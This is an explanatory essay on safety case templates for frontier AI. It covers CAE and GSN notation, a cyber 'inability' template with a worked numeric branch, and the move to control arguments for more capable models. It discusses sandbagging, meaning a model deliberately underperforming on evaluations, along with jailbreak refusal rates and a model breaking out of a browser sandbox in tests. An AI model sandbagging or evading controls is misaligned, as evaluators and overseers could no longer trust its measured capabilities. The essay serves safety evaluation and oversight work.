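# Safety case templates for frontier AI and how they organise disagreement between developers and outside reviewers

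## What a safety case is and who takes part in it

A safety case is a document that uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical sites have written safety cases for decades, often because regulators required them for a licence. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been trying to write them for frontier AI, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. A safety case template sets out fixed claims and the links between them, with evidence slots where the developer of a particular model must supply evidence for a particular claim. Developers and outside reviewers often disagree about whether a model is safe. A shared template lets them identify the step in the argument they disagree about, though it will not make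 them agree.

### The four components

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) give the usual account of what belongs in a safety case for AI. They derive four components from the definition of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

The objectives define what "safe enough" means. In the paper's worked sketch, the developer counts risk as unacceptable if the model has a yearly probability of 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. According to the paper, early cases will probably use vaguer wording or a proxy, such as a level of dangerous capability that the model must not reach. Either way, the objective has to concern an outcome, because showing that the developer followed a standard or ran the best available tests is not the same as claiming that the system is safe. The top claim is that the objective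 has been met, and everything else in the document supports it.

The developer breaks the top claim into smaller claims that together imply it, then breaks those down further until they reach leaf claims, which evidence can support directly or which the developer leaves as open assumptions. The starting presumption is that the system is unsafe, and reviewers check whether the smaller claims imply the larger one and whether the evidence supports the smaller ones.

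Evidence can be almost anything observable that bears on a claim, such as test results, expert judgement, mathematical models or written procedures. The sketch lists an evaluation report with the script that produced it, a report by outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), and a forecast of how much the model's abilities will grow with later improvements. Buhl and colleagues advise reviewers to rerun some of the tests themselves and to judge how much the results prove.

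The scope of a safety case sets the conditions under which its argument holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The developer has allowed for one year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software. After that, the case lapses and the developer must write a new one. Scope is especially difficult for frontier AI because people use these models for so many purposes that nobody can assess every possible misuse individually.

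### One claim in two notations

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model cannot help a novice find software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an intruder into a program. This invented example is much smaller than a real safety case.

Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is a notation named after its three kinds of element. The top claim might be that the model, when used through the public chat service, gives people without security training no meaningful help in finding software vulnerabilities. Under it the developer puts a narrower claim, that novices with the model find no more flaws than novices with only a search engine. The evidence is the report of a trial in which the two groups searched the same programs for planted flaws and did about equally well.

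The example needs two arguments. The first is that the narrower claim is enough to establish the wider one, because help that a search engine already gives is not help that the model adds. The second is that the trial establishes the narrower claim, which requires that the programs resemble real software, that the participants know how to get good answers out of the model, and that the groups are large enough to reveal a difference that matters. Each of these conditions is a side-claim, a claim that an inference in the argument is justified, and each needs its own support. A reviewer might suspect that the planted flaws were so easy to find that both groups found nearly all of them, in which case the trial could not have revealed any help from the model. That suspicion is a defeater, a stated reason why a claim may be false or its support may fail.

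*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published CAE template on cyber risk for connecting evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without stating the argument that links them. This omission matters because, in the example above, the argument contains nearly everything a reviewer could dispute, apart from the trial's raw numbers.

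Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram notation with more kinds of element, and the same example fits into it like this:

| Content of the example | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives novices no meaningful help | Top claim | Goal |
| Compare novices who have the model with novices who have a search engine | Argument | Strategy |
| The first group finds no more flaws than the second | Narrower claim | Sub-goal |
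| Report of the trial | Evidence | Solution |
| What "novice" and "public chat service" mean | Wording of the claim | Context |
| Participants tried as hard as a real intruder would | Side-claim | Assumption |
| Why a search engine is the fair comparison | Part of the argument | Justification |

GSN has separate elements for the developer's assumptions and for the reasons behind a choice of method, so a reader can quickly find the unproved premises. In CAE, the reader has to look for them in the arguments and side-claims. Buhl and colleagues point out that "argument" in CAE means the justification that connects one claim to one piece of evidence, while in GSN, whose usage they follow, it means the whole hierarchy of claims. Two reviewers who both object to "the argument" may therefore be objecting to very different amounts of text.

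It is unsettled which notation suits frontier AI better. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with how to word the top claim and how to quantify confidence in an argument.

### Templates and completed cases

Removing the trial report from the example and leaving the model's name blank turns it into a template. Whoever fills it in must still make the comparison with a search engine and defend the side-claims about the programs and the participants. A completed case covers one version of one model, includes the trial report and how long the conclusion holds, and can turn out to be wrong. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), also use the term "sketch" for a best guess at how the argument for a particular system would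 run, whereas a template is a rough argument that others can fill in for their own systems.

In its 2024 research plan, *Safety cases at AISI*, the AI Security Institute judged that a detailed sketch is easier to inspect for holes than a high-level argument, but less widely usable than a template because its writers have to guess at some details. The institute wanted some of each. Templates also save developers effort, since much of the work in a safety case is arranging records into an explicit argument. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn safety case arguments into hard standards, because they think the method's value comes from arguments made for a specific context. The same objection would apply to a template that developers could fill in but never alter.

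### From nuclear regulation to frontier AI

According to Feakins and colleagues, the British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965. At the time, developers in energy, petrochemicals and transport mostly assured safety by following detailed rules for product design. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that such rules gave developers no reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Safety cases became the alternative and later spread to defence, aerospace, healthcare, high-rise buildings and self-driving cars. Most AI authors adapt the British Ministry of Defence's definition, which asks for a case that is "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". Work on safety cases for frontier AI began in 2024, when the AI Security Institute made them a research programme and the first papers appeared.

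Safety cases are widely used, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work. They add that practitioners mostly believe in the method, while critics blame it for a false sense of assurance. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers justify borrowing the method by its use in other industries, and that this justification fails if they leave out the practices that make up the method. In their view, the main omission is the work done throughout a system's life. An aircraft is fit to fly because engineers made careful decisions from the first design onwards, and the fact that it did not crash in testing is only one part of the argument. Safety cases for AI have tended to start with tests that found nothing alarming just before release. This criticism is fair to most of the early literature, but it fits *Safety cases for frontier AI* less well. That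 paper tells developers to begin the argument during design and to keep checking it after release, though it spends only a page on the matter.

### The parties

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues diagram the simplest version of the process. A writer sends the safety case to a red team, which either returns it with objections or passes it on to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. In real organisations, several parties fill these roles, and they want different things from the document.

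The developer's safety team writes the safety case. The team has the fullest view of the model because it works with the training records, unreleased versions and failed tests. It wants to find gaps while there is still time to close them. But because the team works for a company that wants to release the model, Buhl and colleagues propose that different parts of the organisation write, review and stress-test the case.

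Internal reviewers see much of the same material and answer to the same executives. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI has proposed a stricter process for the training runs of its most advanced models. ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026) describes guidelines under which several senior managers review the safety case and any one of them can veto the run.

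The executives who decide whether to proceed need to know which evidence the conclusion depends on and what would overturn it, and they may know little about the system itself. They also bear the consequences of refusing. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 and, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), later cited the competitive disadvantage this caused as a reason for standards that would also bind its rivals.

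Outside assessors want to reach their own conclusions and be able to publish them. OpenAI divides its work with outsiders into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject experts. Evaluations and probing mainly produce evidence, while a review of methods can examine the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim. In November 2026 the company signed agreements with four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter post by thezvi, quotes OpenAI describing their work as "complementing our safety cases" and promising to give one of them, Transluce, safety case documentation. The assessors see only what the company has agreed to show them, and researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think that is too little.

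Assessors also have commercial interests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that firms in that position should not do this work.

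Government institutes have so far worked on safety cases as researchers. The AI Security Institute wanted to be a hub where companies, academics and civil society could inspect one another's safety case sketches. It hoped to publish the sketches where it could, and to draw general lessons from collaborations that were too sensitive to publish. One reason it gave for starting before anyone could write a full case was that experts disagreed widely.

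Regulators want to know whether a developer has met its legal duties. In the nuclear industry, they approve the safety case before they grant a licence. They start from a weaker position with frontier AI, because developers have more information, have it earlier, and may find some of it hard to convey even when the law requires them to try. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public account of how it meets California's transparency law and the European Union's code of practice, is a company-wide policy, while a safety case is an argument about one system. A safety case would also have to justify the policy, by explaining why a model that stays within the framework's limits is safe enough.

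### What the companies had adopted by late 2026

In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. Both statements can be true if OpenAI now writes safety cases but does not yet hold them to the standard the name implies. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) notes that the September guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and leave out deployment inside and outside the company. Most of the earlier literature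 covered deployment but not training.

Google DeepMind's 2024 framework made a "safety case with red team validation" one of its levels of protection for deployment, as the AI Security Institute recorded at the time. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues still counted DeepMind among the developers whose frameworks include safety cases.

Anthropic has moved away from the term but kept much of the form. In 2024 it planned to require "affirmative cases" for a higher tier of capability. It now publishes periodic risk reports, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is laid out much like a safety case. On misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend), it introduces eight numbered claims under the heading "Claims and core argument", and two of them rest on numbered sub-claims. Claim 3 is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Claim 6 is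 that, if such misalignment did exist, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe, so the reader has to weigh the two together. Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, is effectively a side-claim, though the report does not call it one.

In a list that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin says the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. On that reading, Anthropic still has to give its readers a safety argument but has not promised to halt if the argument falls short, whereas a nuclear operator whose safety case fails gets no licence. According to the same post, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk reporting but agreed that the risk was low.

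## Laying out a shared argument with open places for evidence

The claims in Anthropic's risk report are about Anthropic's own models and staff, but a template needs claims that any developer could adopt. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) was an early and detailed attempt to provide them. Its authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and at the UK's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in 2025.

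Their template is for an inability argument about cyberattacks, which means arguing that the model cannot do the harm even without safeguards. They contrast this with control, where safeguards stop the model from doing harm, and trustworthiness, where the model could do harm but consistently does not. They chose inability because it is the simplest of these arguments and because developers in 2024 already relied on it. A company that releases a model because it did badly on hacking tests is making an inability argument, even if nobody writes it down. The argument no longer works for the most capable models of 2026, though the institute expected cases for stronger models to keep using some inability claims.

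Goemans and colleagues call the template a proof of concept, meant to show that somebody could write such a case, and they warn that some of its claims may turn out to be false. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a short companion to the paper, adds that a full case would need arguments about the developer as an organisation, such as whether it has a sound safety culture and trained staff.

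### How much a template fixes in advance

Templates differ in how much of the work is already done. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) describes two extremes. In a legal template for a will, a lawyer has done all the thinking and the user only fills in names. A word-processor template handles the routine parts and leaves the hard thinking to the user. The paper's own templates are meant to fall in between, as a scaffold that helps people develop and communicate their own understanding of a system.

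Their report, which the safety consultancy Adelard produced for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, covers autonomous systems that contain machine learning, with self-driving vehicles as a main example. It has templates for setting safety requirements, analysing hazards, monitoring the system while it runs, relying on a machine-learning sensor, and changing the system over time. Each diagram comes with a long discussion of possible evidence and what could go wrong with it. The team published an interim version for comment and held two workshops where defence officials and outside experts looked for reasons the claims might fail.

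Goemans and colleagues took ideas about structure from this report but warn that the older literature does not necessarily transfer well to frontier AI. One difference is the starting point. A vehicle's developer can start from a list of what the vehicle must and must not do, because it has a specific job. There is no such list for a general-purpose model, and the cyber template starts from the ways people might misuse it.

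### Decomposition and substitution

Bloomfield and colleagues build their arguments from five standard steps, which Bloomfield and a co-author identified earlier by studying real safety cases. Goemans and colleagues rely mainly on two of these steps.

Decomposition divides a claim into parts. To argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, a developer can list the important ways it might cause harm and argue that the risk from each is acceptable. The argument fails if the list leaves out an important one, so it needs a side-claim that the list is complete.

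Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another that is easier to check. For example, a developer can replace the claim that a model is bad at finding vulnerabilities in real software with the claim that it fails a set of test problems. This substitution relies on the side-claim that the test, and the conditions in which the developer ran it, represent the real world.

The two groups define substitution slightly differently. Bloomfield and colleagues require the second claim to be about an "equivalent" object. In one of their examples, the claim that a component has some property becomes the claim that it meets a set of requirements, and the side-claim is that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. Goemans and colleagues require only a "similar" object. The weaker word is more accurate, because no set of test problems is equivalent to attacking a power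 company, but the side-claim then has to cover the remaining difference. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that they often omit side-claims from their own diagrams for brevity, and say that a real case would have to spell them out and justify them.

### From the objective to a risk model

The cyber template labels claims C, arguments A, evidence slots E and defeaters D. For claims, evidence and defeaters, the number after the letter gives the level, so E3.1 is an evidence slot at level 3. An x in place of the last number marks a side-claim.

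Level 0 of the template states the objective, O, that the system poses no unacceptable risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, which shares two authors with the template, included a sketch that set a numerical limit. The template avoids numbers, on the grounds that nobody can yet evaluate a numerical threshold reliably and that attaching test scores to one would suggest more rigour than exists. It also leaves the decision about how much risk is acceptable, given the model's benefits, to somebody outside the argument.

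Level 1 divides the objective into risk domains. Claim C1.1 is that the model, if deployed, poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Other claims at this level cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and loss of control. The side-claim is that no major domain is missing and that individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable total. Goemans and colleagues put levels 0 and 1 outside the scope of their template but include them to show where a cyber case would fit.

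Level 2 divides C1.1 into conventional attacks (C2.1) and novel attacks (C2.2). A developer can list conventional attacks and test for them, but cannot test for an attack that nobody has thought of. For C2.2, the developer therefore supplies evidence about its own readiness:

- E2.1 is for evidence that it monitors the model, the model's use by others and the wider pattern of cyber threats.
- E2.2 is for a written procedure for revising the safety case when monitoring turns up a new risk.
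- E2.3 is for an emergency procedure for taking the model offline quickly.

All of this shows how the developer would respond if the model turned out to be able to do something new, and none of it is evidence of inability. Feakins and colleagues criticised this part of the template for its missing argument. E2.3 also assumes that the developer hosts the model, because a developer cannot effectively take a model offline after publishing it for anyone to copy.

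Side-claim C2.x is that conventional and novel attacks together cover every relevant attack. Goemans and colleagues leave it as an assumption without evidence because they consider the two categories opposites, which would make the claim true by logic. But the definitions in their glossary are not quite opposites. A conventional attack uses techniques that are well understood and currently observed, while a novel attack uses currently unknown methods. A technique that researchers have described but no attacker has yet tried fits neither definition. Defining "novel" as "not conventional" would close this gap, but developers would then have to include some well-known techniques in a category that the template handles by monitoring alone.

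Level 3 breaks C2.1 down into risk models, each combining a threat actor, a harm vector (the method of attack) and a target. The paper's worked example is C3.1, the claim that the model cannot uplift a technical non-expert in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply.

The glossary defines these terms fairly exactly. Attackers fall into seven tiers, from the non-technical novice to the well-resourced nation state, which may spend up to $1 billion on an operation lasting years. A technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, has some technical skill but knows little or nothing about security, and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to work with. The next tier up, the cybersecurity apprentice, has one to three years of professional experience and the same budget. "Uplift" means raising an attacker to the equivalent of a higher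 tier.

Under that last definition, a model provides no uplift if it makes a data analyst considerably better at hacking but still worse than an apprentice. It also provides none if it lets the same analyst attack a hundred targets instead of one. Goemans and colleagues recognise the second limitation and recommend further research on how AI could increase the volume of attacks.

The template requires a developer to test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that demand the least sophisticated capabilities that could still cause harm, but not every combination of actor, method and target. The reasoning is that a model that cannot manage the easiest ones is unlikely to manage harder ones. This works to the extent that models and people find the same things difficult. A model that fails at something a beginner can do might still be good at something that takes a specialist years to learn,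 in which case testing only the easiest risk models would miss the danger.

In E3.1, the developer justifies its choice of risk models, either by citing work from an authoritative third party or by having outsiders validate its own. In the example, C3.1 covers attacks on critical infrastructure by the second-lowest tier of attacker, though the template also allows for softer targets. There may be good reasons for both choices, and the developer should give them in E3.1. Some attack methods are secret for national security reasons, so a developer may need a government's help to find out whether its list of risk models has gaps.

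### From the risk model to a test result

A developer cannot test C3.1 by having an amateur attack a real power station, so level 4 of the template uses proxy tasks, which are concrete problems on which performance should correlate with performance in the real activity. C4.1 covers a set of vulnerability discovery tasks, and C4.2 a set of exploitation tasks. Both sets consist of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to find a string of text hidden in a target system. A program can mark each challenge by checking whether the player produced the string. For each set, the developer decides which scores correspond to each tier of attacker.

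C4.x, the side-claim that the tasks and thresholds are adequate, is examined at level 5. C5.1 is the claim that the tasks are good proxies, either because they resemble the steps of a real attack or because success at them predicts success at those steps. C5.2 is the claim that the thresholds are in the right place. Establishing this requires knowing how well a technical non-expert and an apprentice would do on the same tasks with only an internet search.

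These claims have two evidence slots, E5.1 and E5.2, for experiments in which people from each tier attempt the tasks and for expert estimates of how such people would do. Goemans and colleagues prefer experiments, but note that volunteers may lack the motives and practical constraints of real attackers. They later add that an inability case loses credibility without reliable data of this kind.

The second assumption that the paper leaves without evidence is C5.x, the side-claim that tasks and thresholds are the only aspects that need checking. Yet the paper mentions among its defeaters that adding up scores within or between task sets may not capture everything a model can do in practice. How to combine scores is arguably a third aspect that needs checking.

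At level 6 the developer chooses how to run the tests. In a fully automated evaluation, the model works through the tasks alone, usually with software that lets it use tools. In an automated evaluation with human oversight, a person can prompt or correct it. In a human uplift experiment, people attempt the tasks and evaluators measure how much better they do with the model's help. Uplift experiments are the most direct test of a claim about helping amateurs, but they are expensive and hard to run well. Automated tests cover a different route to harm, in which a technically skilled attacker builds an autonomous agent around the model and gets more out of it than he would by chatting with it. E6.1 is for expert input on whether the chosen set-ups fit the risk model.

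At level 7, C7.1 is a narrow claim about the result, for example that the model did not score higher than the apprentice baseline on the discovery tasks. The test results support it, and E7.1 is for independent reviews or secondary analyses that would catch a mistake in running the tests or interpreting the results. A side-claim, C7.x, is that the evaluators did not underelicit the model's capabilities. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and a low score proves little if the evaluators did this poorly.

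### Whether the test drew out everything the model can do

Level 8 divides underelicitation into two kinds. In prosaic underelicitation (C8.1), the evaluators did not try hard enough. In sandbagging (C8.2), the model deliberately does worse than it could. (At one point the paper gives prosaic underelicitation the label C7.1, which belongs to the test result.)

How much effort evaluators must make depends on the attacker in the risk model. An amateur will use a model mostly as released, so modest effort may be enough. For a skilled attacker, evaluators may have to use the best known methods: better prompts, tools such as a web browser, software that lets the model plan and act over many steps, and supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task done well). They should repeat the process on a set of practice tasks until the model stops failing for trivial reasons and further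 work improves its results little.

There are three evidence slots at this level:

- E8.1 is for indirect signs of good practice, such as following published elicitation guidelines or passing an audit of the developer's quality management. The developer should also document the elicitation and let independent reviewers see the report and the transcripts of individual runs.
- E8.2 is for evidence that the evaluators keep up with new techniques, for example by watching public leaderboards where teams compete to get the most out of similar models.
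- E8.3 is for the results of supervised fine-tuning.

E8.3 supports both claims. If fine-tuning barely changes the score, the evaluators probably missed little. The evidence also offers some protection against sandbagging, because a model hiding its ability would struggle to keep its score down through training that rewards good answers, unless its abilities had suddenly jumped. The protection is incomplete because the evaluators' examples may be poor, and a nation state might have better ones. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting thresholds conservatively, so that the model would stay below a dangerous level even if its performance later improved somewhat. In 2024 they considered sandbagging hypothetical and very unlikely in models at the time, which is one reason the template gives it little space.

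The third assumption without evidence is C8.x, the claim that these two kinds of underelicitation are the only important ones. The authors defend C2.x as a matter of logic, but whether C5.x and C8.x are true depends on facts about models and testing. The paper describes all three as "left as an assumption".

### Marks for unfinished parts

Goemans and colleagues explain in prose which parts of their template are incomplete. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) has symbols for marking incomplete parts. A hollow diamond at the bottom of a goal or strategy means that the author has deliberately left that line of argument undeveloped. A second symbol means that an element is uninstantiated, so it contains a placeholder in curly brackets that somebody must replace with something concrete. A third symbol combines the two.

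In GSN, the claims for risk models other than C3.1 would carry the hollow diamond, because the paper lists them as possibilities without arguing for them. Each "AI System" in the template would become an uninstantiated placeholder for the name of a real model. C2.x, C5.x and C8.x would appear as assumptions, which the standard defines as "intentionally unsubstantiated" statements. A reviewer could then see from the diagram alone which gaps the developer still means to fill and which it asks the reader to accept.

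GSN began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and its users later extended it from single arguments to patterns, which are reusable argument structures. A pattern can show that a branch repeats (as C3.1 to C3.n do), that it is optional, or that the author must choose among several branches, as a developer does with evaluation set-ups at level 6. The diagram should come with a written definition of when the pattern applies, which assumptions it rests on and what work remains after someone uses it. The author must normally replace or remove all placeholders before delivering a finished argument.

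The 2021 edition of the standard also introduced templates, defining the word more narrowly than AI researchers do. A GSN template is a complete argument with a table of data to put into it, and the published version must not contain undeveloped elements. *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), a set of slides from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, gives an example from aviation. The template argues that a piece of software is acceptably safe within a larger system, and the table lists brake-control and fuel-control software with the hazards each might contribute to. A program could produce the full diagram for either from the same template.

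This is close to the legal will that Bloomfield and colleagues described. The cyber template is a pattern by the definitions in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), because a developer who adopts it still has to work out most of the risk models. An aviation engineer and a policy researcher could agree to "use a template" but expect very different amounts of work.

A third scheme is for software. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, from the standards body Object Management Group, is a common format in which different programs can exchange safety cases, and it can represent both CAE and GSN. The author of a case gives every claim one of six statuses. The cyber template does not use them, but its claims fit them fairly well:

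| Status | What the author declares | Example from the cyber template |
|---|---|---|
| asserted | The claim is true, and readers can expect support for it | C3.1, the worked risk model |
| needsSupport | Further argument or evidence has yet to come | The other risk models |
| assumed | The claim is true, without support | C5.x and C8.x |
| axiomatic | The claim is true by its nature and needs no support | C2.x, if the authors are right about the logic |
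| defeated | Counter-evidence or a counter-argument has overturned the claim | None in the blank template |
| asCited | The claim takes its status from another claim that it cites | C1.1, where a full safety case refers to a separate cyber case |

Distinguishing "assumed" from "axiomatic" claims would separate C2.x from the other two assumptions, which GSN's single symbol would not do. It would also make it easier for a reviewer to raise the gap in the glossary, since finding one attack outside both categories would show that C2.x is not axiomatic.

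The format has a separate flag for elements that belong to a pattern or template, and OMG draws flagged claims with dashed lines in diagrams. An author can attach conditions to a flagged element that anyone who turns it into a real claim must meet. For C4.1, such a condition might be that anyone who enters a threshold must name the group of people whose scores it came from. The statuses record only what the author declares. The specification notes that representing an argument is separate from evaluating it, and a claim marked "asserted" may be entirely wrong. The format is still changing, and in September 2026 OMG listed version 2.4 as a beta.

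### One branch with numbers in it

Suppose a developer fills in the branch under C3.1. All the entries below are invented.

| Label | Entry |
|---|---|
| C3.1 | The model cannot uplift a technical non-expert in finding and exploiting flaws in a water company's systems |
| E3.1 | A national cybersecurity agency agrees that this is one of the easiest serious risks |
| C4.1 | 50 discovery tasks, with the average apprentice score as the threshold |
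| C4.2 | Exploitation tasks chosen, but not yet run |
| E5.1 and E5.2 | With internet search only, 20 technical non-experts solve 12 tasks on average. Ten apprentices solve 27 on average, with scores from 15 to 38. Three professional testers judge the tasks realistic |
| C6.1 | The model works alone, with a browser and coding tools |
| C7.1 | The model solves 17 tasks, which is not more than 27 |
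| E7.1 | An outside reviewer marks the answers again and gets the same total |
| E8.1 | A record of three rounds of elicitation, with scores of 11, 16 and 17 |
| E8.2 | A search of public leaderboards turns up no promising technique that the team had not tried |
| E8.3 | The third round was fine-tuning, which added one task |

A reader can accept C7.1, because the outside reviewer confirms the total and luck is unlikely to explain the gap between the model's score of 17 out of 50 (34%) and the apprentices' average of 27 (54%). If the tasks are like a random sample from a larger pool of similar tasks, the model's score is consistent with a true success rate between about 22% and 48%. However, the apprentices' average comes from only ten people, and the model beat the weakest of them. The score doesn't settle whether the threshold should be the average apprentice or the weakest one, which is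 a question about C5.2.

The last round of elicitation added little, which gives some reason to think that 17 is close to the model's best score. If the team had stopped after the first round, it would have reported a score of 11, slightly below the non-experts.

The model may still help an amateur, since on its own it solved five more tasks than the average non-expert. It might well fail the standard in the earlier invented example, which required that novices with the model find no more flaws than novices with a search engine. It passes here because, under the template, only a rise to the next tier counts.

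The result also does not establish that a non-expert with the model would stay below the apprentice level, which C3.1 requires. If a non-expert can solve 12 tasks alone and the model's 17 include all of them, the two can solve 17 between them. If there is no overlap, they can solve 29, which is more than the apprentices' 27. They might also solve some tasks together that neither could solve alone. A human uplift experiment could distinguish these cases, but the automated test cannot. C6.x, the side-claim that the chosen set-ups fit the risk model, is therefore false for this filled-in branch, even though everything the developer entered is true.

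The empty entry at C4.2 is a further obstacle, made worse by the paper's ambiguous wording. Goemans and colleagues say the proxy tasks are adequate if failure to exceed the threshold "in either task suite" implies that the risk model is of no concern. This could mean that a low score on one set is enough, perhaps because an attacker who cannot find a flaw has nothing to exploit, or that the model must score low on both. The developer can stop here under the first reading but still has to run the exploitation tests under the second. The second reading is safer, because an attacker can look up a published flaw and need help only with using it.

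If the developer runs the missing tests and the results are reassuring, a reader who accepts the proxies, the thresholds and the elicitation can accept C3.1. To support C2.1, the developer must do the same for every other risk model on its list. C1.1 also depends on the monitoring for novel attacks.

The size of the margin also matters, although C7.1 does not account for it. The template treats each claim as either true or false, so a model that solved 26 tasks and one that solved 17 would both satisfy C7.1. The AI Security Institute says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, because doubts about the tests, the thresholds and possible sandbagging then matter more. It did not specify a minimum margin, and it left the thresholds to governments, which were still negotiating them.

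## Changing the argument when a system becomes too capable for it

By September 2026, a developer could no longer make an inability argument about cyberattacks for at least one model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's next model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the rating.

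A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into exploits, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

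Nobody could honestly make C3.1, the cyber template's claim about technical non-experts, for Astra, because a data analyst with unrestricted access to the model would have far more help than an apprentice could give. The public version refuses much of this work, but refusals are a safeguard, so they do not support the claim.

The inability argument had already failed in August, when OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The developer has the burden of proof, so it can no longer use this argument once it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, even if nobody has shown that the capability exists. In OMG's software format, a claim that Astra was below the Critical level would have been marked "needsSupport" in August and "defeated" in September. OpenAI had probably stopped relying on inability some months earlier. In February it released the first model that it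 treated as High, the level below Critical, and it says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since.

When a model becomes too capable for an inability argument, the developer can keep the top claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, but the capability tests now measure how much harm the safeguards have to prevent. Buhl and colleagues warned in 2024 that methods for arguing anything other than inability were less established.

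### Four categories of argument

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the possible arguments into four categories: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. They illustrated these with four reasons to think that a diamond is safe from a potential robber: he is an infant, he is in jail, he does not steal, or the head of a security service vouches for the diamond's safety. They expected developers to move through the categories in this order as AI became more powerful.

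An inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting, even if the developer published the model for anyone to download and modify. A control argument uses the same reasoning but only has to hold while specified restrictions are in place. A red team looks for the best strategies for causing harm, and the developer shows that none of them works under those restrictions.

A trustworthiness argument requires the developer to show that the model behaved well in a wide variety of reliable tests and will continue to do so after release. Clymer and colleagues name two obstacles. Conditions after release may differ from those in the tests, for example because millions of users try harder to break the model than the testers did. Rare inputs that never came up in testing may also make the model behave disastrously. A deference argument requires AI advisers that judge safety at least as reliably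 as human decision-makers and report their judgements honestly. The case for trusting the advisers is itself a trustworthiness argument.

Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments on practicality, maximum strength and scalability, and none got full marks on all three. They rated tests of dangerous capabilities highly for strength but poorly for scalability. They expected these tests to stop working before AI could automate half of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, in any of the ten largest economies, because a system that capable would probably also have some dangerous abilities, such as earning money and copying itself across the internet. Until then, they wanted developers to show a wide margin of safety by testing easier versions of the dangerous tasks and reporting how difficult a version the model could complete.

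Safeguards against misuse fall into more than one category. Monitoring a model's outputs is a control measure, but Clymer and colleagues list resistance to jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training) under trustworthiness. Most companies use both, and a malicious user has to get past both. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides misuse cases into those based on inability and those based on mitigations. This division is more convenient for misuse because a red team can attack all the safeguards together and measure how long it takes to succeed.

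### Turning red-team effort into an estimate of risk

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a refusal rate does not measure how long a determined person would need to get everything they wanted, or how many people would try. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer could use safeguard tests to estimate both.

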